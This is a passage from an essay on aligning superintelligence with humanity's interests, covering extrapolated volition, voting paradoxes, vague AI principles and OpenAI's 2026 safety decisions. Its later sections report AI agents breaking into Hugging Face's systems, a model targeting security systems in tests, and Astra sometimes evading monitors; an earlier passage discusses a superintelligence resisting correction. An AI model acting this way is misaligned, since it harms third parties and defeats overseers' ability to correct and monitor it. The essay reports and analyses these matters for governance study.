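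Yudkowsky also hopes CEV would give rival builders less to fight over. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who fear making a moral mistake and wonder what they would advise an American atheist in the same position. He would refuse to follow the Qur'an, so they could more realistically advise him to allow for his own errors and include everyone in the extrapolation. They ought then to take that advice themselves. The argument is appealing, but it works only on builders who already suspect they may be wrong.

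A serious problem with CEV is that people's wishes may conflict however much they learn. A monk who believes that labour brings him closer to God and a man who wants to surf all day could both know every fact about work and still disagree about whether to end it. Where wishes conflict, a cautious system would do very little, which is safe but isn't much help to the people it is meant to serve.

The result may also depend on how the programmers set up the extrapolation. Yudkowsky admits that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard, and doesn't mind as long as people end up somewhere nice. But suppose Fred were instead ashamed of pitying Steve and wished he were ruthless. Making him more like the person he wishes he were would count in favour of murdering Steve. Other people's wishes might prevent the murder, but not in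 a society that admired ruthlessness.

The answer would also be difficult to check. Yudkowsky points out that an American from 1800 would be horrified by much of life in 2000, including some of the improvements. If people today were horrified by the system's plans, that wouldn't prove the plans were bad. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But a judge who rejects anything shocking will block moral progress, and one who has learned to ignore shock may approve a disaster. Yudkowsky says he would not set such a system irrevocably in motion without verifying it, but he leaves open what would count as verification.

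Until somebody solves that problem, CEV is also easy to abuse. A builder could dismiss any vote by claiming the voters would have decided differently if they had known more, and nobody could prove the claim false. Yudkowsky himself thinks people helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering, though he thinks a superintelligence calls for different precautions.

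### When majorities go round in a circle

Taking people's votes as they stand avoids that abuse, but even an honest vote can fail to produce an answer. Suppose three equal groups of voters must choose between ending paid work, halving the working week and keeping work as it is.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | End | Halve | Keep |
| Group 2 | Halve | Keep | End |
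| Group 3 | Keep | End | Halve |

The people in group 3 like their jobs, but if things have to change, they would rather have a full basic income than half a job on half pay. As a result, whichever option the system chooses, two-thirds of the voters would prefer a particular alternative. Groups 1 and 3 prefer ending work to halving it, groups 1 and 2 prefer halving it to keeping it as it is, and groups 2 and 3 prefer keeping it as it is to ending it.

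This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle, and it lets whoever organises the vote get any of the three results by changing the order of the choices, without changing any ballots. If people first choose between ending and halving work, ending wins, and then loses to keeping it. If they first choose between halving and keeping, halving wins, and then loses to ending. If they first choose between ending and keeping, keeping wins, and then loses to halving.

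In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty goes well beyond majority voting. He considered procedures that take each person's ranking of the options and produce a ranking for society. As Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explain, he wanted such a procedure to meet these conditions:

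- Unrestricted domain: it works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: society's ranking covers all the options and never goes round in a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: society's ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no individual whose strict preferences society always follows, whatever everyone else wants.

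Arrow's theorem is that no procedure can meet all five conditions when a finite group of two or more people ranks at least three options. Majority voting between pairs fails social ordering, as the example shows. Points systems fail independence. If each voter in the example gives two points to their first choice and one to their second, all three options tie. If group 1 then moves "halve" from second place to last, "keep" overtakes "end", although nobody has changed their mind about which of those two is better.

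Despite the theorem, majority voting works well when people can arrange the options in a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Here the natural order is keep, halve, end, but group 3 breaks the pattern by ranking the middle option last. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that no other order would work for this kind of cycle either. But if group 3 came to prefer half a job to no job, halving the week would beat both alternatives.

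Arrow's theorem also covers only procedures that use rankings. If people could report how strongly they felt, a procedure could use that too, though someone would have to decide how to compare the strength of different people's feelings. A builder who must decide by rankings can drop one of the theorem's conditions. The theorem rules out a perfect voting method, but people can still have interests in common and choose fairly between imperfect methods.

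### Choosing an imperfect method

Conitzer and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, philosophers and others, argue that AI developers should learn from social choice theory, the study of how groups can make decisions from individual preferences. Arrow's theorem in that field proves that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Conitzer and colleagues say that the usual response is to relax one condition, independence, which requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two. This leaves many reasonable voting methods, which can pick different winners. In one of their examples, with 23 voters, four rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. B wins if the option with the most first choices is elected. A wins if C, which has the fewest first choices,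 is eliminated and its votes go to those voters' second choices. C wins if each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second.

| Method | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for a first place, one for a second | C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20 |
| Instant runoff | Eliminate the option with the fewest first places and recount | A, by 12 votes to 11 over B |
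| Ranked pairs | Compare options in pairs and, if the majorities form a cycle, drop the narrowest one | B |

With the same ballots, each method produces a different winner. People therefore need to agree on the method before anyone knows the votes.

The method should also suit the decision. When people choose between chatbot answers, many of the answers are nearly identical, which can distort a vote. Conitzer and colleagues imagine diners choosing a restaurant, with 52% for Chinese food and 48% for Indian. If someone lists the two floors of the Chinese restaurant separately, its supporters split 26% to 26% and the Indian restaurant wins. In a vote on the future of work, a government could split support for a plan it disliked by listing several slightly different versions of it.

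People may also lie about their ratings to influence the result. If two people rate an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3, the average is 5. The third person can lower the average to 4 by rating it 0 instead. The median, or middle rating, is 6 either way, so exaggerating doesn't change it. No reasonable voting method removes every incentive to misreport, but some make it much harder to benefit from doing so.

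AI developers already combine people's preferences, often without describing it as voting. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers, developers train a reward model to predict those choices, and then they train the system to produce answers that score highly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that under idealised conditions the standard version of this method ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would. It therefore tends to reward answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate. This may be fine for a chatbot, but critics say it favours bland answers. In practice, because the reward model has to score all answers with the same limited set of parameters, it can even rank one answer above another when everybody prefers the second.

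Simple comparisons don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose one policy gives everyone a benefit of 2, and another gives half the population 3 and the other half 1. The average is the same, but anyone who cares about equality will prefer the first. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person can't distinguish these cases, but two can, under fairly mild assumptions. This improvement takes little extra effort, though they proved it for simplified models of how people choose.

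One way to handle cycles is a "maximal lottery", in which the system picks an option at random, using probabilities chosen so that no other option or mixture would be more popular on average. In the vote about work, each option would get a one-in-three chance. Under standard assumptions about how people make comparisons, this method also comes close to the smallest worst-case loss of welfare that any method can guarantee. A lottery makes sense for a chatbot that answers the same question a million times, because different views all get a share of the answers. It is harder to accept for a decision that people make once, because two-thirds of the voters would still prefer one particular alternative after the draw, and fair odds might not console them.

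Another answer is to build several systems, so that people who disagree can each have one that suits them. Conitzer and colleagues note that diners who disagree can go to different restaurants, but that several AI systems with different goals might come into conflict. People who wanted no superintelligence would also be exposed to everyone else's.

### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried letting the public write the rules for a chatbot. They asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules and vote on one another's proposals through Polis, an online platform. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the statements that had wide support across groups with different opinions into a constitution, a written list of principles for training a model. They then compared a model trained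 on the public's constitution with one trained on Anthropic's own.

The two constitutions had about half their ideas in common. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reported that the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions, including age, religion and disability. It did about as well as the other model on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. So asking the public was practical, but the organisers dealt with disagreement largely by leaving out the statements that divided people. That is sensible for a chatbot's manners, where a missing rule does little harm, but it wouldn't work for a question like whether to end work, where the disagreement is what has to be resolved. Halpern and colleagues add that even with a constitution, someone still has to decide what to do when its principles conflict.

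Later projects have also asked people outside the United States. In 2025 OpenAI had more than 1,000 people from around the world judge answers to contested questions, compared their views with its written rules for its models, and changed some of the rules. The Collective Intelligence Project now runs regular Global Dialogues with people in dozens of countries. Researchers are also building tools that help people find common ground before they vote, such as the Habermas machine, an AI mediator that Halpern and colleagues mention. Such tools could reduce the number of cycles if discussion made people's preferences more single-peaked. But all this work concerns systems that people can try out and complain about, and a useful opinion about living in a world that nobody has seen is much harder to form.

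### Leaving the answer for later

Given these difficulties, some people would rather not specify humanity's interests in full. They think a superintelligence should avoid disasters, let people correct it and keep many futures open, so that people can work out the rest as they go. Gabriel partly supports this view. He distinguishes minimal alignment, which aims at some plausible set of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from maximal alignment, which aims at the best values. He thinks we may eventually need more than the minimum, but he warns against tying AI too closely to present morality. Yudkowsky complained that people who proposed moral principles for AI never included an escape clause in case they had chosen the wrong ones.

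This approach leads to a quite sensible response to the vote to end work. The system could offer everyone an income for five years and take over the jobs that people left. Meanwhile, it would keep the training colleges open and maintain the factories and old equipment, so that people could go back to work if they were miserable.

Including an off switch may not be enough to make a superintelligence correctable because, as Bostrom argued, a superintelligence with a fixed goal would tend to protect that goal. Builders would need a system that accepts correction even when it interferes with what the system is doing. CEV doesn't quite provide this, because its escape clause depends on what people would want after extrapolation, so the system might not treat their protests today as a reason to stop.

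Even if the engineering works, somebody has to decide whose corrections count. The system serves the government if only the government can correct it, and the cycle comes back if the majority can. Suppose the system has ended paid work. Two-thirds of the voters would rather have their old jobs, so they correct it. Two-thirds would then prefer a shorter week, so they correct it again. After that, two-thirds would prefer to end work altogether, and this third correction, as democratic as the first two, brings everyone back to where they started.

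One way to stop this is to require four-fifths of voters to approve any major change. None of the three options can get that against both of the others, so work would stay as it was, which suits group 3 well. Such a rule is reasonable for irreversible changes, for much the same reason that Yudkowsky wanted more agreement for doing things than for preventing them. But it favors whoever already likes the way things are.

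People may also lose the wish to correct the system. After twenty years without work, they might have forgotten what they enjoyed about it, or the system might have persuaded them to be content. To judge whether their contentment is a good sign, we need some idea of what is good for them, which this approach was meant to avoid. Keeping futures open requires the same kind of judgment, because nobody can keep all of them open, and choosing which ones to protect means deciding which are worth having. Waiting also closes off some futures, including those of people who die in the meantime.

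This approach mostly postpones the question. Its one definite claim about people's interests is that they are better off if they can change their minds, which is enough to rule out a regime that nobody can ever remove or a false utopia with no way back. Postponement is also more reasonable than it first sounds, since people who keep control may learn a lot from trying things. A drafter who relies on this approach should specify who may correct the system, how they will decide, and which changes need wider agreement because they are irreversible. The drafter will still need some account of interests to choose between reversible policies, such as the shorter week and the basic income.

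## Checking whether a principle is precise enough to follow

Even a drafter with a good account of people's interests can write a principle that nobody knows how to follow. Critics have accused both precautionary principles and AI ethics principles of this kind of vagueness. It is a different charge from incoherence, because an incoherent principle gives contradictory orders, while a vague one gives no clear order at all. The charge of vagueness combines four complaints:

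- Meaning: people don't agree on what the key words mean.
- Ranking: the principle has several aims, with no order of priority when they conflict.
- Actor: nobody can tell who has to do anything.
- Breach: nothing that anyone does would clearly count as breaking it.

A principle can be unclear about who must act or about what they must do, and the two problems need different fixes. "Every laboratory must make its systems fair" identifies who must act but doesn't define fairness. "Someone should lock the server room" describes a clear action but doesn't specify who must do it.

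### Words without an agreed meaning

At least 84 groups had published principles for AI by 2019, according to Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. He argues that words like "fairness" and "dignity" are essentially contested, meaning reasonable people interpret them differently because their political and philosophical beliefs differ. The disagreement appears only when someone tries to apply the word, so people who sign the same principle may not agree about what to do. Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, think most people can support "the benefit of humanity" because it commits them to almost nothing. They contrast it with companies' promises not to develop technology for autonomous weapons. Those promises are narrow enough to hold people to, so many people reject them.

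Munn (2022) goes further in *The uselessness of AI ethics*. He notes that even the oil and gas industry promotes AI in the name of sustainability, and argues that companies can define such words to fit whatever they already planned to sell. The AI researcher Bill Hibbard makes a similar point about two Asilomar principles that call for sharing the benefits and prosperity that AI creates. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) observes that this could mean subsistence payments for people who lose their jobs and enormous wealth for the owners of the machines.

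Contested words still have clear cases. A company that kept all the gains and control for itself would not be "benefiting all of humanity" on any reading of that phrase. But few builders will be so blatant, and it helps little with the cases people will actually argue about.

The key words of the precautionary principle have the same problem. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, ask what counts as a "threat of harm" in the Wingspread wording. If the slightest indication is enough, someone who uses a little weed killer in a kitchen garden may be threatening the environment. If the principle requires evidence, the drafter must specify how much. The more evidence it requires, the less it applies when the science is uncertain, which is when people need it.

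They also find four meanings in "precautionary measure": not doing the risky thing, making harm less likely, limiting the harm, and repairing it afterwards. For superintelligence, these might mean not building it, testing it in isolation, keeping power stations off its network, and setting up a compensation fund. Each would satisfy the wording, but the fund would be useless after human extinction.

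### Aims that conflict

The Wingspread statement protects both human health and the environment, but Turner and Hartzell point out that it doesn't rank them for cases where they conflict, such as genetically modified crops that might feed hungry people but damage the environment. Whittlestone and colleagues give an example from AI, in which a committee of the British House of Lords called it unacceptable to deploy a system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it can fully explain its decisions. Taken literally, this requirement would forbid a program that diagnoses a disease more accurately than doctors but can't explain how, even if every patient wanted it.

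The Asilomar principles have no order of priority either. Principle 14 is that AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible", and Principle 22 is that self-improving systems need strict controls. A laboratory that gives everyone a copy of a self-improving system does well on Principle 14 but badly on Principle 22. Mittelstadt adds that no ranking of principles is universally accepted, so agreement on a list of principles doesn't justify any particular way of resolving conflicts between them.

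Safety can also conflict with keeping costs down. Turner and Hartzell note that people can nearly always think of another precaution to take. The Rio wording deals with this by requiring only "cost-effective" measures, but people can't tell which measures are cost-effective unless they understand the causes of the harm fairly well, and the principle is meant for situations in which they don't.

### No one who must act, and no way to break the rule

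The Wingspread statement uses the passive voice (precautionary measures "should be taken"), so it doesn't specify who should act. Turner and Hartzell try assigning responsibility to whoever is "doing or contributing to" the activity, but then they have to ask whether a shopper who buys modified food is contributing. With superintelligence, the contributors might include the chip maker, the investors and everyone who pays for a subscription. In Conn's *Joshua Greene Interview* (2017), Greene, a psychologist, describes what happens when responsibility is unclear. Engineers leave safety to managers, who leave it to lawmakers, who leave it to a commission full of people from the companies.

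Some principles are also almost impossible to break. Turner and Hartzell point out that a polluter who takes no precautions complies with the Rio wording, as long as he doesn't give scientific uncertainty as his excuse. Greene saw the same problem in Asilomar Principle 16, under which humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI. Since people build the systems, he couldn't think of a decision a system might make that nobody had in some sense delegated to it.

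Even a clear breach may carry no penalty. Munn gives the example of an advisory council that Google announced in 2019 to check its projects against its AI principles. The council had no power to stop any of them. O'Hara (2026), in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*, says more generally that there is no legal demand to be ethical.

### Whether principles change what developers do

For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios involving ethical decisions. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, and compared their answers with a control group's. The code made no observable difference to their answers. Murphy-Hill said in a release from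 his university, NC State (2018), that keeping an up-to-date code was admirable but the profession now had to ask what would promote ethical behaviour.

Munn also cites interviews at five companies developing AI, where every participant thought ethics was important and none said their development work took it into account. Together, these studies are decent evidence that giving developers a general code changes little. They are weaker evidence about a specific rule enforced by an inspector, because the experiment used imaginary cases with no penalties.

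General principles may also work indirectly. According to Mittelstadt, doctors treating patients rarely refer to high-level principles. They follow hospital policies and precedents that other people have based on those principles. An experiment that showed doctors the principles just before a decision might therefore find no effect, even if the principles had shaped the hospital's policies for decades. But Mittelstadt also says that AI development has fewer institutions to turn principles into policies and precedents.

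### Rules and standards

The best reply to the objection that the principle is vague is that the law uses vague words all the time. Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a rule, because lawmakers decide what it requires before anyone drives. A duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, because a court decides what it required after an accident. "Reasonable care" is no more precise than "benefit", but courts have heard so many cases that every driver can know that reading messages at the wheel breaches the duty.

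Rules tend to work better when the same situation keeps recurring, when people need to know in advance what they may do, and when people would gain a lot by interpreting a vague word in their own favour. Standards work better when situations vary a great deal, when the facts change quickly, or when people could obey the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. The technology behind superintelligence changes fast, which favours a standard, but its builders have billions of dollars at stake in how a standard is interpreted, which favours a rule.

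Medicine shows how standards can become more precise. Mittelstadt traces the American Medical Association's code from its first version in 1847, which covered only professional conduct, to today's highly detailed document. But he notes that disasters prompted many improvements in medical ethics. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. We can't rely on disasters to refine a principle about superintelligence, because the first one might kill everyone.

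A precise rule written early may draw the line in the wrong place. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, describes what happened to SB 1047, a California bill that covered AI models according to how much computation went into them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because it would not have covered smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous or more so. An earlier draft also covered models that someone could reasonably expect to perform as well as those above the computation threshold. That clause was a standard designed to catch models the rule missed, but political pressure led to its removal. Drafters worried about this problem should therefore consider combining a precise rule with a broader standard.

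Bronwyn Howell, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, doubts that regulators can draw such lines. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) presents her argument that precautionary risk management suits older kinds of AI but not models like ChatGPT. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, sorts applications by expected risk. Howell's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024) argues that this can't prevent harms nobody can foresee. She prefers rules for particular uses, and accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns. Like the innovation principle, this approach works only if people can recover from the harm. It also doesn't cover a system that becomes dangerous during training, before anyone uses it.

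AEI's own example of precaution, drug approval in the United States, suggests a better answer: a principle for superintelligence can establish who must justify what to whom without deciding every case in advance. A drug company must test a new drug extensively, show that it meets the safety standard, and get approval before selling it. "Safe" isn't a precise word, but the company knows that it may not sell the drug until the regulator agrees. Regulators apply the standard to each drug before the public is exposed, so nobody has to wait for a disaster to find out what the standard means.

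A principle needs more than clarity to be good law. In *The precautionary principle in international law*, Ellis tests the precautionary principle against the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's eight requirements for law, which include being clear and not requiring the impossible. The demand "Prove that the risk is zero" is clear, but it is impossible to meet.

Greene defends general wording on different grounds. The Asilomar principles were meant to be general enough for wide agreement but specific enough not to be empty, and Greene, like Bostrom, saw great value in agreeing on the common good principle early. Turner and Hartzell accept that a vague principle can be useful as a banner for people with a shared commitment, but deny that it can then guide anyone's decisions. They also suspect that no one can make the precautionary principle precise without making it less plausible. That may have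 been too pessimistic, since Hartzell, later writing as Hartzell-Nichols, drafted the detailed eight-condition principle for catastrophes.

### Five questions, applied to Principle 23

A reader can test whether a principle is usable by asking who acts, what triggers the action, what the action is, who judges it, and what ends it. The table applies these questions to Asilomar Principle 23, as the Future of Life Institute published it, and gives one possible way to fill each gap.

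| Question | Answer in Principle 23 | Possible addition |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | None | Any company or government that trains the system |
| On what trigger? | Developing superintelligence | Before training a system that its builder expects to do most AI research without people, or as soon as tests show that an existing system can |
| Doing what? | Serving "widely shared ethical ideals" and "the benefit of all humanity" | Publish who will control the system and how people will share the gains, and make both commitments binding |
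| Judged by whom? | None | An independent body that includes members from countries with no such project and can refuse permission |
| Ended by what? | None | Permission ends the wait, but the duties last as long as anyone runs the system |

Principle 23 states that superintelligence "should only be developed" in certain ways, using the passive construction that Turner and Hartzell criticised. The contrast with "one state or organization" rules out a sole beneficiary but doesn't assign anyone a duty. Putting the duty on whoever trains the system avoids arguments about who contributes to development. Chip makers and cloud companies could have a smaller duty to stop supplying a builder who has been refused permission.

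The trigger needs to come earlier because no one can confirm that a system is superintelligent until it exists. Until then, a laboratory can say, perhaps honestly, that it is only building a better assistant. The ability to do AI research is a sensible earlier trigger because a system with that ability could help build its successor. This trigger might still miss something dangerous, as California's threshold might have. The addition also includes tests because a builder can get around "expects" by claiming to have been surprised.

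Principle 23 joins its two conditions with "and", so a builder must meet both and doesn't have to rank one above the other. A project that would benefit everyone but violate a widely shared ideal, such as not risking people's lives without their consent, would not be allowed. The principle doesn't rank the ideals themselves, so the independent body would have to resolve conflicts between them, such as between freedom and equality, case by case and explain its decisions publicly.

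"For the benefit" also describes a purpose, which is hard to verify, so the additions replace it with facts that others can check. The Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* presents the windfall clause as a policy that would serve the common good principle, and it is easy to check whether a company has made a payment. Payments don't give others control over the system, so the published commitments should also identify who can give it orders or change its goals, and require the independent body's consent before any change in who holds these powers.

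Hibbard refused to sign the Asilomar principles because they didn't require builders to reveal the purpose and workings of their systems. Without this disclosure, he wrote, the public has to trust "technology elites" to resolve the principles' ambiguities reasonably. He cited Volkswagen, which hid its emissions cheating in secret software. The independent body would therefore have to examine the system itself rather than rely on the company's description. Hibbard wanted builders to disclose their systems' purpose and workings to everyone, even if that meant losing their competitive advantage. Confidential inspection would protect more trade secrets, but the public would then have to trust the inspectors.

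It matters when Principle 23's duties end, even though it is not a ban. "Developed" might cover only the period before launch, so a company could build a system for everybody and sell control of it to one government a week later. The duties have to continue while the system is running, and permission should lapse if the builder breaks them. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is clearer about when it ends because it sets two conditions for lifting its prohibition, although people could argue about whether either had been met.

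Suppose a government secretly trains such a system in a military laboratory, and its leaders sincerely believe they are protecting humanity. Under the original wording, critics would have to prove that the leaders' real purpose was national advantage. Under the revised wording, nobody has to judge the government's motives, because it is in breach from the first day for not asking permission.

The revised version would be much harder to agree on than the original, because few governments seem likely to accept foreign members on a body that could stop their projects. A drafter can keep the original sentence as the aim and put the detailed version beneath it as a rule. If the trigger turns out to be set at the wrong point, people can then change it without renegotiating the aim.

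## Turning the principle into a developer's commitments

A developer can bind itself to a principle without waiting for governments to agree on one. AI companies have written two kinds of commitment. A statement of purpose describes whom the company's technology is for, as Principle 23 does. A framework of capability thresholds sets levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards or stop. OpenAI has published both, and in 2026 it built a model that tested them.

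### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI's 2018 charter made an unusually definite promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described this clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to keep the company's incentives in line with a good outcome.

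The promise says who would act, when and how, which is more than Principle 23 does. But OpenAI would have judged for itself whether a rival shared its values and how close the rival was to AGI, a term with no agreed definition. The charter also gave OpenAI a reason to judge rivals harshly, because it committed the company to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities".

As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI never used the clause. Euronews (2026) reported in April that the company's new principles had dropped it. Earlier that month, Sam Altman had written that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody had the ring. Sharing might well stop one company from ruling everyone, but it does nothing to slow a race, whereas the clause could have taken one competitor out of it.

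Four months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If he was right, some rival had probably been within two years of AGI while the promise still applied, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Dario Amodei pointed out in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic was an obvious candidate. But OpenAI could have said that Astra isn't AGI, or that Anthropic has the wrong values, and nobody else had the authority to overrule it.

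### Who can enforce the mission

OpenAI's mission statement has lasted longer than the promise, but its wording keeps changing. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the company removed the word "safely" when it restructured as a for-profit business. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the versions year by year. The 2024 version reduced several sentences to one aim, to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", where the earlier text had only "humanity". The statement still specifies whom AGI should benefit, but it no longer mentions safety.

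OpenAI still commits to safe development in other documents, but its managers can rewrite those. The mission has a different legal position because it belongs to a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, and state officials supervise charities. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* quotes California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who said of the 2025 restructuring that his office had "secured concessions that ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose". If that purpose doesn't mention safety, officials have less basis for requiring it. Bonta did predict that the company would prioritize safety, so the concessions may partly make up for this. The Fletcher School also expects that selling shares to the public would put more pressure on OpenAI to make money for its shareholders. Neither those shareholders nor Californian officials are accountable to the girl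 in Azerbaijan, although the mission covers her.

Private lawsuits are an uncertain way to enforce a mission. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it, alleging that it had strayed from its original purpose. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial because Musk had not shown that he was likely to win. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had kept to its mission.

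Companies that share the aim of benefiting everyone can still build very different systems. In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised a "personal superintelligence" for everyone, which each person would direct towards their own goals. He contrasted this with a central system that does all the valuable work while people live on a share of its output. That November Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, proposed a "humanist superintelligence" that would work on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, within limits that people set.

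Suppose a man wants help designing a virus. Under Meta's plan, he has his own superintelligence, so Meta would need a way to stop it from helping him. Under Microsoft's plan, he might never get access to a system that could help, but somebody would also have decided what everyone else may use.

### From a measured ability to a halt

Thresholds are more specific than statements of purpose. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI systems. A model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, because it could do harm before anyone outside the company uses it.

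Manson's three parts are all there. The harm condition is the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The knowledge condition requires a plausible causal route from the ability to the harm, much like Resnik's filter, and some way of measuring the ability. The remedy depends on the threshold. For cybersecurity, a model with the right tools is Critical if it meets either of these tests:

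- Without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. A model goes through several steps before it reaches that point:

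1. Staff run automated tests, with scores set in advance that suggest a model may have reached a threshold.
2. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for deeper tests, including by outside experts.
3. The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, using its judgement as well as the scores.
4. If the model has crossed it, staff describe their safeguards in another report, and the group judges whether these "sufficiently minimize" the risk.
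5. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

On the five-question test, the Framework is weakest on who judges, because everyone with a say works for OpenAI or sits on its board. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the document guarantees no safety practices. Their argument is supported by the leadership's power to reject the group's advice. The halt also depends on OpenAI specifying a standard, and a critique posted online, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to a Critical model. OpenAI wrote in the Framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical.

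The Framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that the 2025 revision split safety experts, some of whom praised OpenAI for publishing an update voluntarily.

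### What OpenAI did in 2026

OpenAI made five important decisions about its most capable models between August and September 2026. The table shows which written rule, if any, the company cited for each.

| Date | Decision | Rule cited |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Pause work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | The Critical cybersecurity threshold, which OpenAI could not rule out |
| 18 August | Announce a two-week pause in some training and keep the largest planned run on hold | The same threshold, along with a security incident |
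| 1 September | Declare Astra Critical, and prepare to release it with limited access to its cyber abilities | The Preparedness Framework |
| 25 September | Stop training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | None in the reports; another incident prompted it |
| 28 September | Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | None in the reports; OpenAI referred to its "bar" for safety |

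The August announcement was a good example of precaution. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described the results so far as preliminary. The company acted because it couldn't show that Astra was below the threshold, so the uncertainty counted against the model. But it paused only the Astra work that didn't meet the new controls, not all development.

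OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the longer pause. One was the evidence about Astra, and the other was a July incident in which different agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by earning rewards for successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. It also extended its automated monitoring to more training and testing, which takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the models it monitors. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that, days earlier, Anthropic had insisted its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down.

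OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August. Four days later, it declared the model Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to run commands on the host computer. OpenAI had apparently reached its highest threshold without making the update it had promised. It was still planning to revise the Framework in mid-August, and it was still working on rules for training when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* weeks after the release.

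The company judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, and it had some evidence for that judgment. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding security systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

Other tests were less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers told it to try. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the UK government's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. These results and the more reassuring ones may both be accurate, because they come from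 different tests. But a company that chooses its own tests and decides whether the results are good enough can easily give too much weight to the favourable ones.

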